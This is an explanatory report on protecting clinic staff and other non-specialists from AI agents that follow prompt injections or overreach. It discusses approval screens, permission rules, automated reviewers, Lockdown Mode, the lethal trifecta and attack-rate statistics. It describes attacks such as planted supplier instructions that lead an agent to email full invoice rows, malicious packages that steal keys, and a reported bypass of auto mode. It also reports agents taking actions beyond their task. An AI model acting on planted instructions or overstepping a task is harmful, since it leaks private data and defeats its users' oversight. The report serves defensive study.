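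The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found it easy to believe that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, though he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic had commissioned a prompt-injection test in which no attack on its newest models in auto mode succeeded, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He described an outside software package whose instructions tell the agent to download necessary files with a second package, which then steals the user's data. He was not sure how any version of auto mode could stop that, and he planned to look for ways to run agents without access to anything an attacker could exploit.

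Anthropic has since extended auto mode beyond programmers. In an update dated 22 October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The published figures all come from Claude Code, where users approve commands to a computer, so the clinic's manager can't learn from them how often the reviewer would catch an email with the wrong patient's X-rays attached.

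### What the request leaves out

Users can't act on a fact that an approval request doesn't show. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused files or could be made to. They describe an agent that asks to run an ordinary command for building a program. If the project contains a malicious component, the command also runs a hidden script that copies the user's login key. The request shows only the command, so even a careful reader would not learn about the script from it.

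Sometimes the missing fact lies several steps back. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and to send the outside auditor summary totals only.
2. The agent reads a supplier's note with planted instructions and copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
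3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The email breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put into the file in step 2. The clinic's address list would not prevent this kind of violation. If the manager had told the assistant to send her accountant monthly totals, and the assistant attached every patient's treatments and payments, the email would still go to a listed address.

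Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The screens showed progressively more, except that the last one rearranged the facts of the third:

| Screen | What it would show in the invoice example | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
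|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | Also the exact file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Log | Also the user's original instruction and every step so far, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Organised by consequence | The facts in the log, with a statement connecting the file to the invoice rows | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

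The last screen shows the user's instruction verbatim at the top. Just above the buttons, a statement that begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" links to the steps that support it. The screen doesn't label the email a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. People approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the short description, 39 with the log, and 29 when the same facts were organised around the consequence. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the reorganised facts than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The reorganisation may not have affected what people approved, although they did decide about five seconds faster with it.

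Comprehension improved along with the decisions, from 57.1% of questions answered correctly with the short description to 76.7% with the log and 81.7% with the reorganised screen. With only the log, people have to work out which earlier steps matter, and they often fail at that kind of inference, as the experiments on encryption and secure hardware also showed. A single statement is not always enough either, since people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest screens when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

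A good screen also takes time to read. The figures assumed earlier for the clinic justified about 72 seconds of security work a day, enough for two requests at 33 seconds per decision. The receptionist would have time to read such a screen for an email that sends records to someone new, but not for every appointment reminder.

The statement about the invoice rows comes from monitoring software that records what the agent did and tracks where each file's contents came from. It doesn't rely on the agent's own account, which an attacker might have influenced. But if the monitor is wrong, the screen presents a false statement as fact, and Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people would notice the error.

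In tests without any people, letting the monitor block actions itself reduced the number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The paper suggests letting the software block what it can clearly identify and asking a person when evidence is missing. In the clinic, the receptionist might then see a request only when the monitor could not trace where an attachment came from.

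### Rules that people write for themselves

Standing rules seem to avoid the problem of attention, because the manager can write them when there is time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested them with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's request. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

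One group of 34 people decided whether to allow each action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for the participant to decide. A third group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The people with their own rules blocked 39.6% of overreach, compared with 59.6% for those with case-by-case approval and 53.9% for those with the automated check. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with case-by-case approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with the automated check, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

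Participants set most of their rules to request approval instead of deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow".

People who had written rules also approved more of what reached them. The table gives the share of requests approved for five of the seven overreach actions:

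| Action beyond the task | Decided on every action | Automated check first | Own rule set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this difference arises because the people who still received requests were more permissive. Someone firmly opposed to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and would then receive no requests about it. But this can't explain the overall result. Even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refusal, 60% of overreach actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

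The experiment can't show why, but perhaps people who had just written security rules felt that they had already dealt with security and could relax. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a vendor would not have noticed the weaker protection by surveying its customers. Before the simulated day began, some participants had answered "never" to an example of an action that later reached them under an "ask" rule. In 24 of these 56 cases, the person approved the action anyway.

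These results need caution because the session took only about 11 minutes on average and the simulated day put nobody's money or data at risk. Yan also added people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar among the first 94 participants alone. Overreach is not always harmful, either. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and many people would be glad to have an assistant make it.

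Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise. It postpones the decision until someone may be too busy to make it well, even though it sounds more cautious than "allow". If the clinic's manager sets outgoing email to "ask", she also hands the decision to the receptionist, though she may feel that she has restricted the assistant. The settings page could make this clearer by estimating how many requests a week the rule would send him.

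People had reason to avoid the other two choices, because the categories were so broad that either firm answer could be wrong. "Never" would have stopped both of the simulated assistant's attempts to read private information without blocking anything necessary, but people could not know that in advance, and only 10 of 35 chose it. For spending, "never" would have blocked the $35 ride to the airport that the user needed.

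### Narrower rules

A narrower rule can be easier to commit to. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that sits between an agent and its tools and offers permissions with limits attached. When an agent asks to email a financial report, a typical request offers "Allow" and "Always allow", and "Always allow" covers every future email, whatever the recipient or attachment. ConLeash lets the user limit the permission to certain files and recipients, and the agent has to ask again before it sends anything else or writes to someone new.

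Sixteen people tried both kinds of request in a set of tasks. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when "Always allow" had no limits. People therefore seem willing to grant lasting permissions when they can see the limits. The limited permissions also meant fewer interruptions, because 41.9% of the agent's actions fell within a boundary the user had already approved.

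This is encouraging, but the 16 participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and all already used AI agents. The researchers were testing their own system, and they measured which options people chose and liked, not whether people approved fewer harmful actions. Before the experiment, only 3 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always allow" just to stop the requests. For people who approve requests without reading them carefully, a narrow option helps mainly by limiting the damage a careless click can do.

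ConLeash also lets people type a prohibition in ordinary words, such as never sending a certain tax form to others, and translates it into a rule that software enforces. For the clinic's manager, this could be as convenient as an instruction box and more reliable. Participants wrote 48 prohibitions, and the system translated and enforced 45 of them correctly. The other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". In a separate test on recorded tasks, the system could not enforce a rule against inviting outsiders to calendar events because it could not tell an organisation's own addresses from others. The manager would need to see the translated rule, or at least some examples of what it blocks, before relying on it.

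Outside the laboratory, people often write rules that are much too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a request. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that allowed almost as much, but it does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A typical rule allows any command that starts with the name of the programming language Python. A Python program can delete files or send them anywhere, so this rule allows much more than people may expect from permission to use one tool.

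These users were programmers, and many probably knew what Python can do. The clinic's manager could make the same mistake without knowing it, for example by allowing all of gmail.com when she only meant to let in one dentist. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on, so that dangerous commands can't bypass the reviewer. That is safer, but a rule still visible in the user's settings may not be in effect.

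An assistant can also make fewer requests by asking the user to approve a plan instead of each step. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a design called ACE asks for one decision on an abstract plan, and the coding agent Devin also asks users to approve a plan. On Monday morning, the receptionist might approve "answer the appointment requests and forward the two referrals to listed dentists". Claude Code's users reject many plans, so he might read this one more carefully than his thirtieth request to send an email. But he would approve it before the assistant opened the insurer's message, so the plan would protect the clinic only if software then prevented the assistant from doing anything else.

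Software could also learn what to allow from people's past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations, and built a model that predicted their answers with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model made only predictions it was confident in, but this left 74.1% of cases without a prediction. These figures measure agreement with people's choices, and the researchers found that people often granted too much or too little access. A model trained on such choices would learn the same mistakes, including a tired receptionist's habit of approving requests.

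### Why unsafe approval rates differ so much

People approved 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but as few as 24% of the unsafe requests in the study of approval screens. The experiments differ in so many ways that neither figure describes how careful people are in general:

| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 86% | 24% to 55%, depending on the screen | 40% to 67%, depending on the design |
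| How common they were | One per session | 6 of 12 requests | 7 of 18 actions |
| What participants were doing | Coding | Reviewing requests | Supervising an assistant |
| What counted as unsafe | A clearly dangerous command | An action that broke the user's restrictions | An action that went beyond the task |

The request interrupted the testers while they were programming. In the other two experiments, participants only had to judge requests. The HAT-Lab participants, who, like the testers, had a main task to finish, also missed most attacks.

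The definition of "unsafe" also matters. Some of Yan's approvals are not mistakes, because somebody who approves $12 travel insurance may simply want it. Approving a clearly dangerous command is a mistake, so the testers' 86% is more worrying, even though they had nothing of their own at stake.

How often an attack occurs may matter most. Participants who used the best of the four screens refused 75.8% of unsafe requests, but also 14.2% of harmless ones. That trade-off is good when half of all requests are malicious. If only one request in 1,000 were malicious, which may still be far more than a dental clinic would see, a receptionist with the same refusal rates would turn down nearly 190 harmless requests for every malicious one he stopped. Patients would wait for their records, the manager would complain, and the receptionist would soon start approving requests more readily. Hossain and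 colleagues expect habituation to become the dominant risk when violations are rare.

The receptionist's situation shares features with several experiments, but none of them measured how many unsafe requests someone in his position would approve. Like Anthropic's testers, he is busy with other work and almost never sees an attack. His requests, however, would be about emails and patients, which he understands better than most people understand computer commands.

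### An automated reviewer that users cannot predict

If busy people approve most dangerous requests, software could decide instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a software reviewer that does this. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits within the user's project. For most other actions, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so an attacker's email can't reach the reviewer directly.

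The reviewer first runs a quick check that flags anything that might be dangerous, then a slower check that reconsiders what the first flagged. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent asks the user.

In the clinic example, a reviewer of this kind would see the receptionist's request to go through the weekend's email and deal with anything routine, and then an attempt to send a month of patients' files to an address he never mentioned. It would probably block that email. The specialist's request to transfer a patient's X-rays would be harder to judge, because the reviewer would have to decide whether "anything routine" covers the transfer.

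In March, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to some code, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. How well the reviewer protects users therefore depends partly on how precisely they phrase their requests, and few are likely to realise this.

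It rarely gets in the way of ordinary work, wrongly blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 actions by the company's own employees. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then based on the March figures it would block about five harmless actions for every dangerous one it stopped, while people using the best approval screen would block nearly 190. The two tests used very different material, so this comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

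The receptionist can't see or predict these decisions. Anthropic publishes the reviewer's rules, and organisations can edit them. But he can't tell from a rule against sending internal data outside the organisation whether the reviewer will treat a specialist's practice as outside or the transfer as authorised. If the reviewer wrongly lets an email through, no approval request appears, and nothing else on his screen shows the mistake. He can learn roughly what kinds of action the reviewer blocks, but not what it will do with a particular email or which emails he still has to check himself.

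The reviewer doesn't keep track of permissions the user gave earlier, though users could easily assume that it enforces them. Li and colleagues replayed 50 recorded work sessions and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed, such as deleting a folder in a project the user had not opened to the agent. Auto mode flagged six of them, while ConLeash flagged 278. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a failure of auto mode, which judges whether an action is dangerous in itself. They also defined the boundaries themselves, and ConLeash was built to detect them.

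When Li and colleagues described a case in which auto mode would approve an action and ConLeash would ask for approval, all 16 participants preferred ConLeash. One thought it "better to be bothered than have catastrophic consequences". But most had admitted that they did not read requests carefully. A request gives no protection if the person approves it without reading it, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

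Sending the reviewer's doubts to the user would make them visible, but it would also lose much of the protection. Yan's automated check did this. It identified all seven overreach actions and passed them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked every action it marked as uncertain, it would have stopped all seven, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

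Anthropic says auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. This advice is consistent with the experiment with the testers, because a careful person may do better than auto mode even if the average person does much worse. But the advice is hard to follow because people can't tell how careful they will be after fifty requests.

A vendor can at least keep part of the protection predictable. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's auto mode, explicit rules to deny an action still apply, and explicit rules to ask still produce an approval request. With similar controls, the clinic's manager could forbid the assistant from sending patient records to unlisted addresses, require it to ask before writing to a new recipient, and leave everything else to the reviewer. She could explain each rule to a patient in one sentence.

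For everything else, she would have to choose between the receptionist and a reviewer. If the receptionist decides, the decisions stay visible, but he would probably approve many requests that he should refuse. The reviewer would catch more of those requests, but neither she nor the receptionist could predict its decisions. Each firm rule she writes leaves fewer cases in which she has to make this choice, but the people in Yan's experiment set most of their rules to "ask".

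## Protections stated as a rule and protections stated as a failure rate

The clinic's manager can explain a firm rule in one sentence because she only has to name the action it forbids, without describing the attacker. "The assistant cannot send email to an address that is not on the list" is true no matter who wrote the malicious email or how the model responds to it. She can check the rule herself by reading the list and then asking the assistant to email an address that isn't on it, such as her private one.

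"The filter stops 98% of attacks" is as short as a rule, but a non-specialist can't do much with it. She would have to know which attacks the vendor tried, whether anyone reworded the failed ones and tried them again, and whether the filter has changed since the test.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, the optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outside connections, is a rule-based protection that ordinary people can turn on themselves. It is meant for a kind of theft that has three steps:

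1. ChatGPT reads a web page, file or message that contains malicious instructions.
2. It follows them and collects private information from the conversation or a connected app.
3. It sends the information somewhere the attacker can read it.

Lockdown Mode acts only on the third step. OpenAI warns in its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that malicious instructions can still reach ChatGPT, for example in an uploaded file, and make its answers wrong.

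The owner of a website can see every address that visitors request from it. If ChatGPT requested a page whose address ended in a patient's name, the owner would learn the name, whatever was on the page. Lockdown Mode prevents this by having ChatGPT read stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI explains that no live request then leaves its network, so an attacker's website has nothing to record. The disadvantage is that a stored copy may be out of date or missing.

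The mode treats other features differently:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Live web browsing | Stored copies only |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web, but people can still upload and generate images |
| Deep Research, which compiles long reports from the web | Off |
| Agent Mode, which carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Programs written in Canvas, an editing window | No network access |
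| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them, but it can use files that people upload |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex, the coding assistant | No change |

Lockdown Mode's effect on connected apps, such as email, is harder to summarise because it depends on the account. On personal accounts and on Business accounts that a firm sets up for itself, it blocks live access to outside services, and actions in them, where these conflict with its protections. In a workspace that an organisation manages centrally, it doesn't turn off every app, and an administrator chooses which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow an action, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that its effects stay hidden from a malicious actor. Sending email to anyone who writes in wouldn't meet that condition.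 Two clinics could therefore both have Lockdown Mode on but differ in whether their assistants can email strangers.

On a personal or self-managed account, the receptionist can also turn the mode off for a single chat, which leaves that chat with only ordinary protection. He might well do this when a search returns last year's opening hours for a specialist.

The sentence "ChatGPT cannot open live web pages in this chat" is accurate and useful, but "Your data cannot leave" would be false, and OpenAI does not claim it. The company says some risk remains through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques. TechRadar reported one such newly discovered technique, a sandbox escape.

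### From executives to everyone

When OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026, it offered it only to large organisations, schools and healthcare providers. OpenAI said the mode was for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives at prominent organisations, and that most people did not need it. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to self-managed Business accounts.

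Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the mode because it does not rely on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. But he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. The inference is sound, since the mode would have little purpose if the default settings already blocked these ways of stealing data. But the mode's existence doesn't show how often the default settings fail, and they could fail very rarely.

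OpenAI has changed its wording on how serious a risk prompt injection is. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* quotes an FAQ in which OpenAI wrote that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". The current help page still includes the question of whether it is a major risk, but OpenAI now answers that it is "a known security risk", without saying whether it is major.

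Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, whose advice is more useful to a manager deciding whether to turn the mode on. Stuckey wrote that the mode is not for everyone but suits people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on, or the data they handle. The clinic's staff handle medical records, so the third reason applies to them even though none of them is a prominent executive.

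Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* that Lockdown Mode disables ChatGPT's Finances tool and shopping agents. If the clinic's assistant ran on a self-managed ChatGPT account, the mode would probably also stop it from sending email, which is much of the reason the manager bought it.

### The lethal trifecta

Most assistants have no lockdown button, and people who connect several tools create combinations that no vendor has tested. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers them a rule of thumb. An agent is dangerous when it has all three of these capabilities:

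- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

He advises never combining all three. A layperson can follow this advice just by checking what the agent is connected to, without judging how clever the model is or whether an email looks suspicious.

The clinic's assistant has all three. The manager could remove any one of them, at a different cost each time:

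| Capability | Where the assistant gets it | How the manager could remove it | What the clinic would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Patients' forms and X-rays in the inbox | Connect only a mailbox for general enquiries | Help with referrals and records |
| Outside content | Emails and web pages | Let it read email only from listed senders, and turn off browsing | Help with new patients and unfamiliar insurers |
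| Sending information out | Email and web browsing | Let it write drafts that the receptionist sends, and turn off browsing | Automatic replies and web searches |

Removing private data is harder than it looks, because patients will email their medical histories even to a general mailbox. An inbox contains both private data and outside content, so the manager can't easily keep one and remove the other. Willison considers sending information by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system much less useful, and the table supports this. An assistant that can draft emails but not send them still does most of the writing.

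But if the receptionist sends 40 drafts a day and spends ten seconds checking each, he needs almost seven minutes, compared with the 72 seconds of daily security work that the earlier assumptions about the clinic justified. An address list would limit his checking to the few drafts addressed to someone new. The assistant would still have a way to send information out, but only to people the manager has chosen.

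### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and is written for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions that send nothing out, such as deleting a file. Meta makes an exception for agents that need all three properties, provided they are supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

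Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like the clinic's. Its developer can let it read email only from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The clinic satisfies the rule if its assistant can send information out only by email to listed addresses, so the manager also has to restrict web browsing.

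### Where the two rules are too loose or too strict

An agent can obey both rules and still do damage. Suppose the manager gives the assistant a public mailbox and control over a booking calendar that shows only free and occupied slots. A malicious email could make the assistant cancel every appointment next week. Neither rule forbids this, because the assistant has no private data. Willison raised this objection in an online discussion, *New prompt injection papers*, after Meta had marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as "safe" in a diagram. He regretted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. Meta has since revised the diagram.

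The rules also don't cover false information. An email could lead the assistant to leave a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary. In a dental clinic, that could be worse than a leak, although Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence" results of prompt injection.

People can misjudge whether an agent has a way to send information out. Willison points out that data can leave when a tool loads an image or offers a link for the user to click. His *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a case in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Opening such a message could leak data even though it went only to the user, so a manager who thought only about email addresses would have missed this route.

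The exception for human approval is probably the weakest part of the Rule of Two in practice, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. Meta acknowledges that designs that satisfy the rule can fail if a user confirms a warning blindly. An assistant that asks the receptionist before every email satisfies the rule, as does one that can't write to strangers at all, but the second protects patients much better when the receptionist is busy.

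The rules are too strict for other tasks. A patient writes, "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" To answer, the assistant has to read an outside email, look up the patient's booking and send a reply, so it needs all three capabilities. Much front-desk work is like this. The risk is small if the software lets the assistant send only a date and time to the address already in the patient's file, but someone who only counts capabilities would forbid the task or require approval. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. This would include an assistant that answers patients overnight.

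Doing the work in a set order can solve some of these cases. Meta suggests that an agent could search the web without access to private data, then gain that access once software has switched off its ability to communicate. The clinic's assistant could look up a specialist's opening hours, lose its web connection, and only then open the patient's file to draft a referral. The assistant would stay more useful this way, but the manager could no longer check the arrangement by counting the assistant's capabilities, and would have to trust that the vendor had built the switch correctly.

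Both rules of thumb work well for showing the manager that a configuration needs attention. They are less reliable for showing that a configuration is safe, and Meta describes its own rule as a supplement to other security principles.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Many people will keep all three capabilities because they want an assistant that can do the whole job. They then depend on statistical protections. The strongest published result for such a protection comes from a test of Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer described earlier.

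Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run prompt-injection attacks against several models in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's competing product. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic and ran each one 10 times, for 720 attempts per model. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Anthropic reports percentages, from which the approximate counts follow:

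| System | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | About 2 of 2,160, if these are the same three models | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automated review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

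Anthropic paid for the test and has a commercial interest in auto mode. That is a reason to have someone else repeat the test, as Willison wanted, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results table, so none of the models in the table faced attacks adjusted to its own weaknesses. It's unclear which company this favoured. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work best on other Claude models, but Anthropic may also have trained the newer models to resist attacks that worked on the older one.

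The test used versions available on 17 July 2026. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of its automated review shortly before the results appeared, which could change the results. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, so the test did not include the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

The table is weak evidence of how well auto mode works. With permission checks bypassed, the Claude models apparently failed only twice in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model. The GPT-5.6 Sol results are better evidence that an automated reviewer can help, since successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 between the two settings.

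A test in which no attacks succeed also doesn't prove that none can. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode.

A product also has more than one failure rate. Auto mode missed none of the prompt injections in this test, but it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with testers and 17% of the real cases of overreach in March. When the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding work, auto mode missed 7% of them, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. These figures can all be correct because each covers a different set of dangers. A vendor that published only the 0% figure would mislead its customers, even though the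 figure is accurate.

### How much a clean test can rule out

A true success rate above zero can produce a clean test by luck. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 720 fail is

(1 − p)^720

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.4%. If the true rate were any higher, at least one attack would have succeeded in more than 95% of such tests. The result is therefore evidence that these attacks succeed at most about 0.4% of the time, or 4 in 1,000. When no attacks succeed in a test, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

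But the 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, because Trajectory Labs repeated each one 10 times, and a model that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it again. In the extreme case, the repeats add no information, so the test amounts to 72 attempts and the same calculation gives a limit of about 4%. The right limit lies somewhere between the two, and the higher one is the more cautious choice.

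The 5.83% success rate could also describe different risks, because each scenario was tried ten times. The 42 successes could have come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from four that worked every time and a fifth that worked twice. An attacker would much prefer the second case, because he could reuse a reliable attack on every customer.

Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Repeating the test more times would not extend them to techniques that Trajectory Labs did not try.

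### One attack or a thousand

The chance that at least one of n independent attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 63%. A protection that fails once in a thousand attacks is therefore more likely than not to fail somewhere in a thousand attacks. Other values give:

| Chance that one attack succeeds | 5 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
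| 0.4% | 2% | 33% | 98% |
| 4% | 18% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Here n is the number of attacks, not emails. The clinic receives 200 emails on each of 250 working days, and the earlier example assumed that one in 10,000 was malicious, which makes five attacks a year. The first column of results therefore applies to the manager. If 0.1% of attacks succeed, she has a 1 in 200 chance of a successful attack in a year. If 4% succeed, the chance is nearly 1 in 5.

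The last column is closer to the vendor's position. If 1,000 clinics use the same assistant and each receives one attack, a rate of 0.1% probably means that at least one clinic loses its records, even though each clinic faced a small risk. How good a filter has to be therefore depends partly on how many attacks it faces. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade", and he has since said the same of 99%. He is right if an attacker can keep trying, or if a vendor has thousands of customers. But a clinic that receives five crude attacks a year is much safer with a 99% filter than with none. The manager would still be wrong to treat the filter as a reason to skip the address list.

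Real attackers adapt, so their attempts aren't independent and don't have a fixed chance of success. Success rates measured with fixed attacks therefore understate what attackers can achieve. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that near-zero attack success rates on public tests create a false sense of security.

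*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so people did not run out of ideas. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a persistent attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.5, and about eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

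Newer models have replaced most of these, and the competition was easier than a real attack because participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

A success rate also depends on the attacker's resources. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest attack budget. If a vendor published either figure without the budget, the clinic manager couldn't tell whether it applied to an opportunistic spammer or to someone targeting her clinic specifically.

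### How rules hold up against a persistent attacker

Rewording an email a thousand times won't help an attacker get past an address list that works correctly, because the wording has no effect on the list. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of the difference between the two kinds of protection. It tested nine defence setups against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a check in ordinary application code, which examined each answer before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

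That check only had to protect a few planted secrets. Software can detect a known password much more easily than a patient's medical history, which people can word in many ways. The result supports strict checks on things that software can identify exactly, such as an address.

More flexible rules need harder tests. For systems that check every action of an agent against a policy, Narisetty and colleagues propose tests in which attackers know the policy and design their attempts around it. In June 2026 they considered it an open question whether such systems would keep their low failure rates or do as badly as earlier defences had. They also propose counting how often a system asks the user for approval, because each request gives an attacker a chance to deceive the user.

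Rules usually fail because of a gap in what they cover or a mistake in the software. In a case Willison describes, Salesforce limited where one of its agents could send information, but the list of trusted addresses still contained a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain. Salesforce corrected the list, and the rule worked again. Until someone finds and fixes such a mistake, the rule fails every time an attacker exploits the mistake, and users can't learn of this risk from a one-sentence description of the rule. The one-sentence explanation of the clinic's address list therefore needs a second sentence stating who keeps the list current.

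### Natural frequencies

A failure rate takes longer to explain than a rule, but research on medical risks offers some help with the wording. Much of it recommends natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in a whole group, without rescaling the subgroups to a common size.

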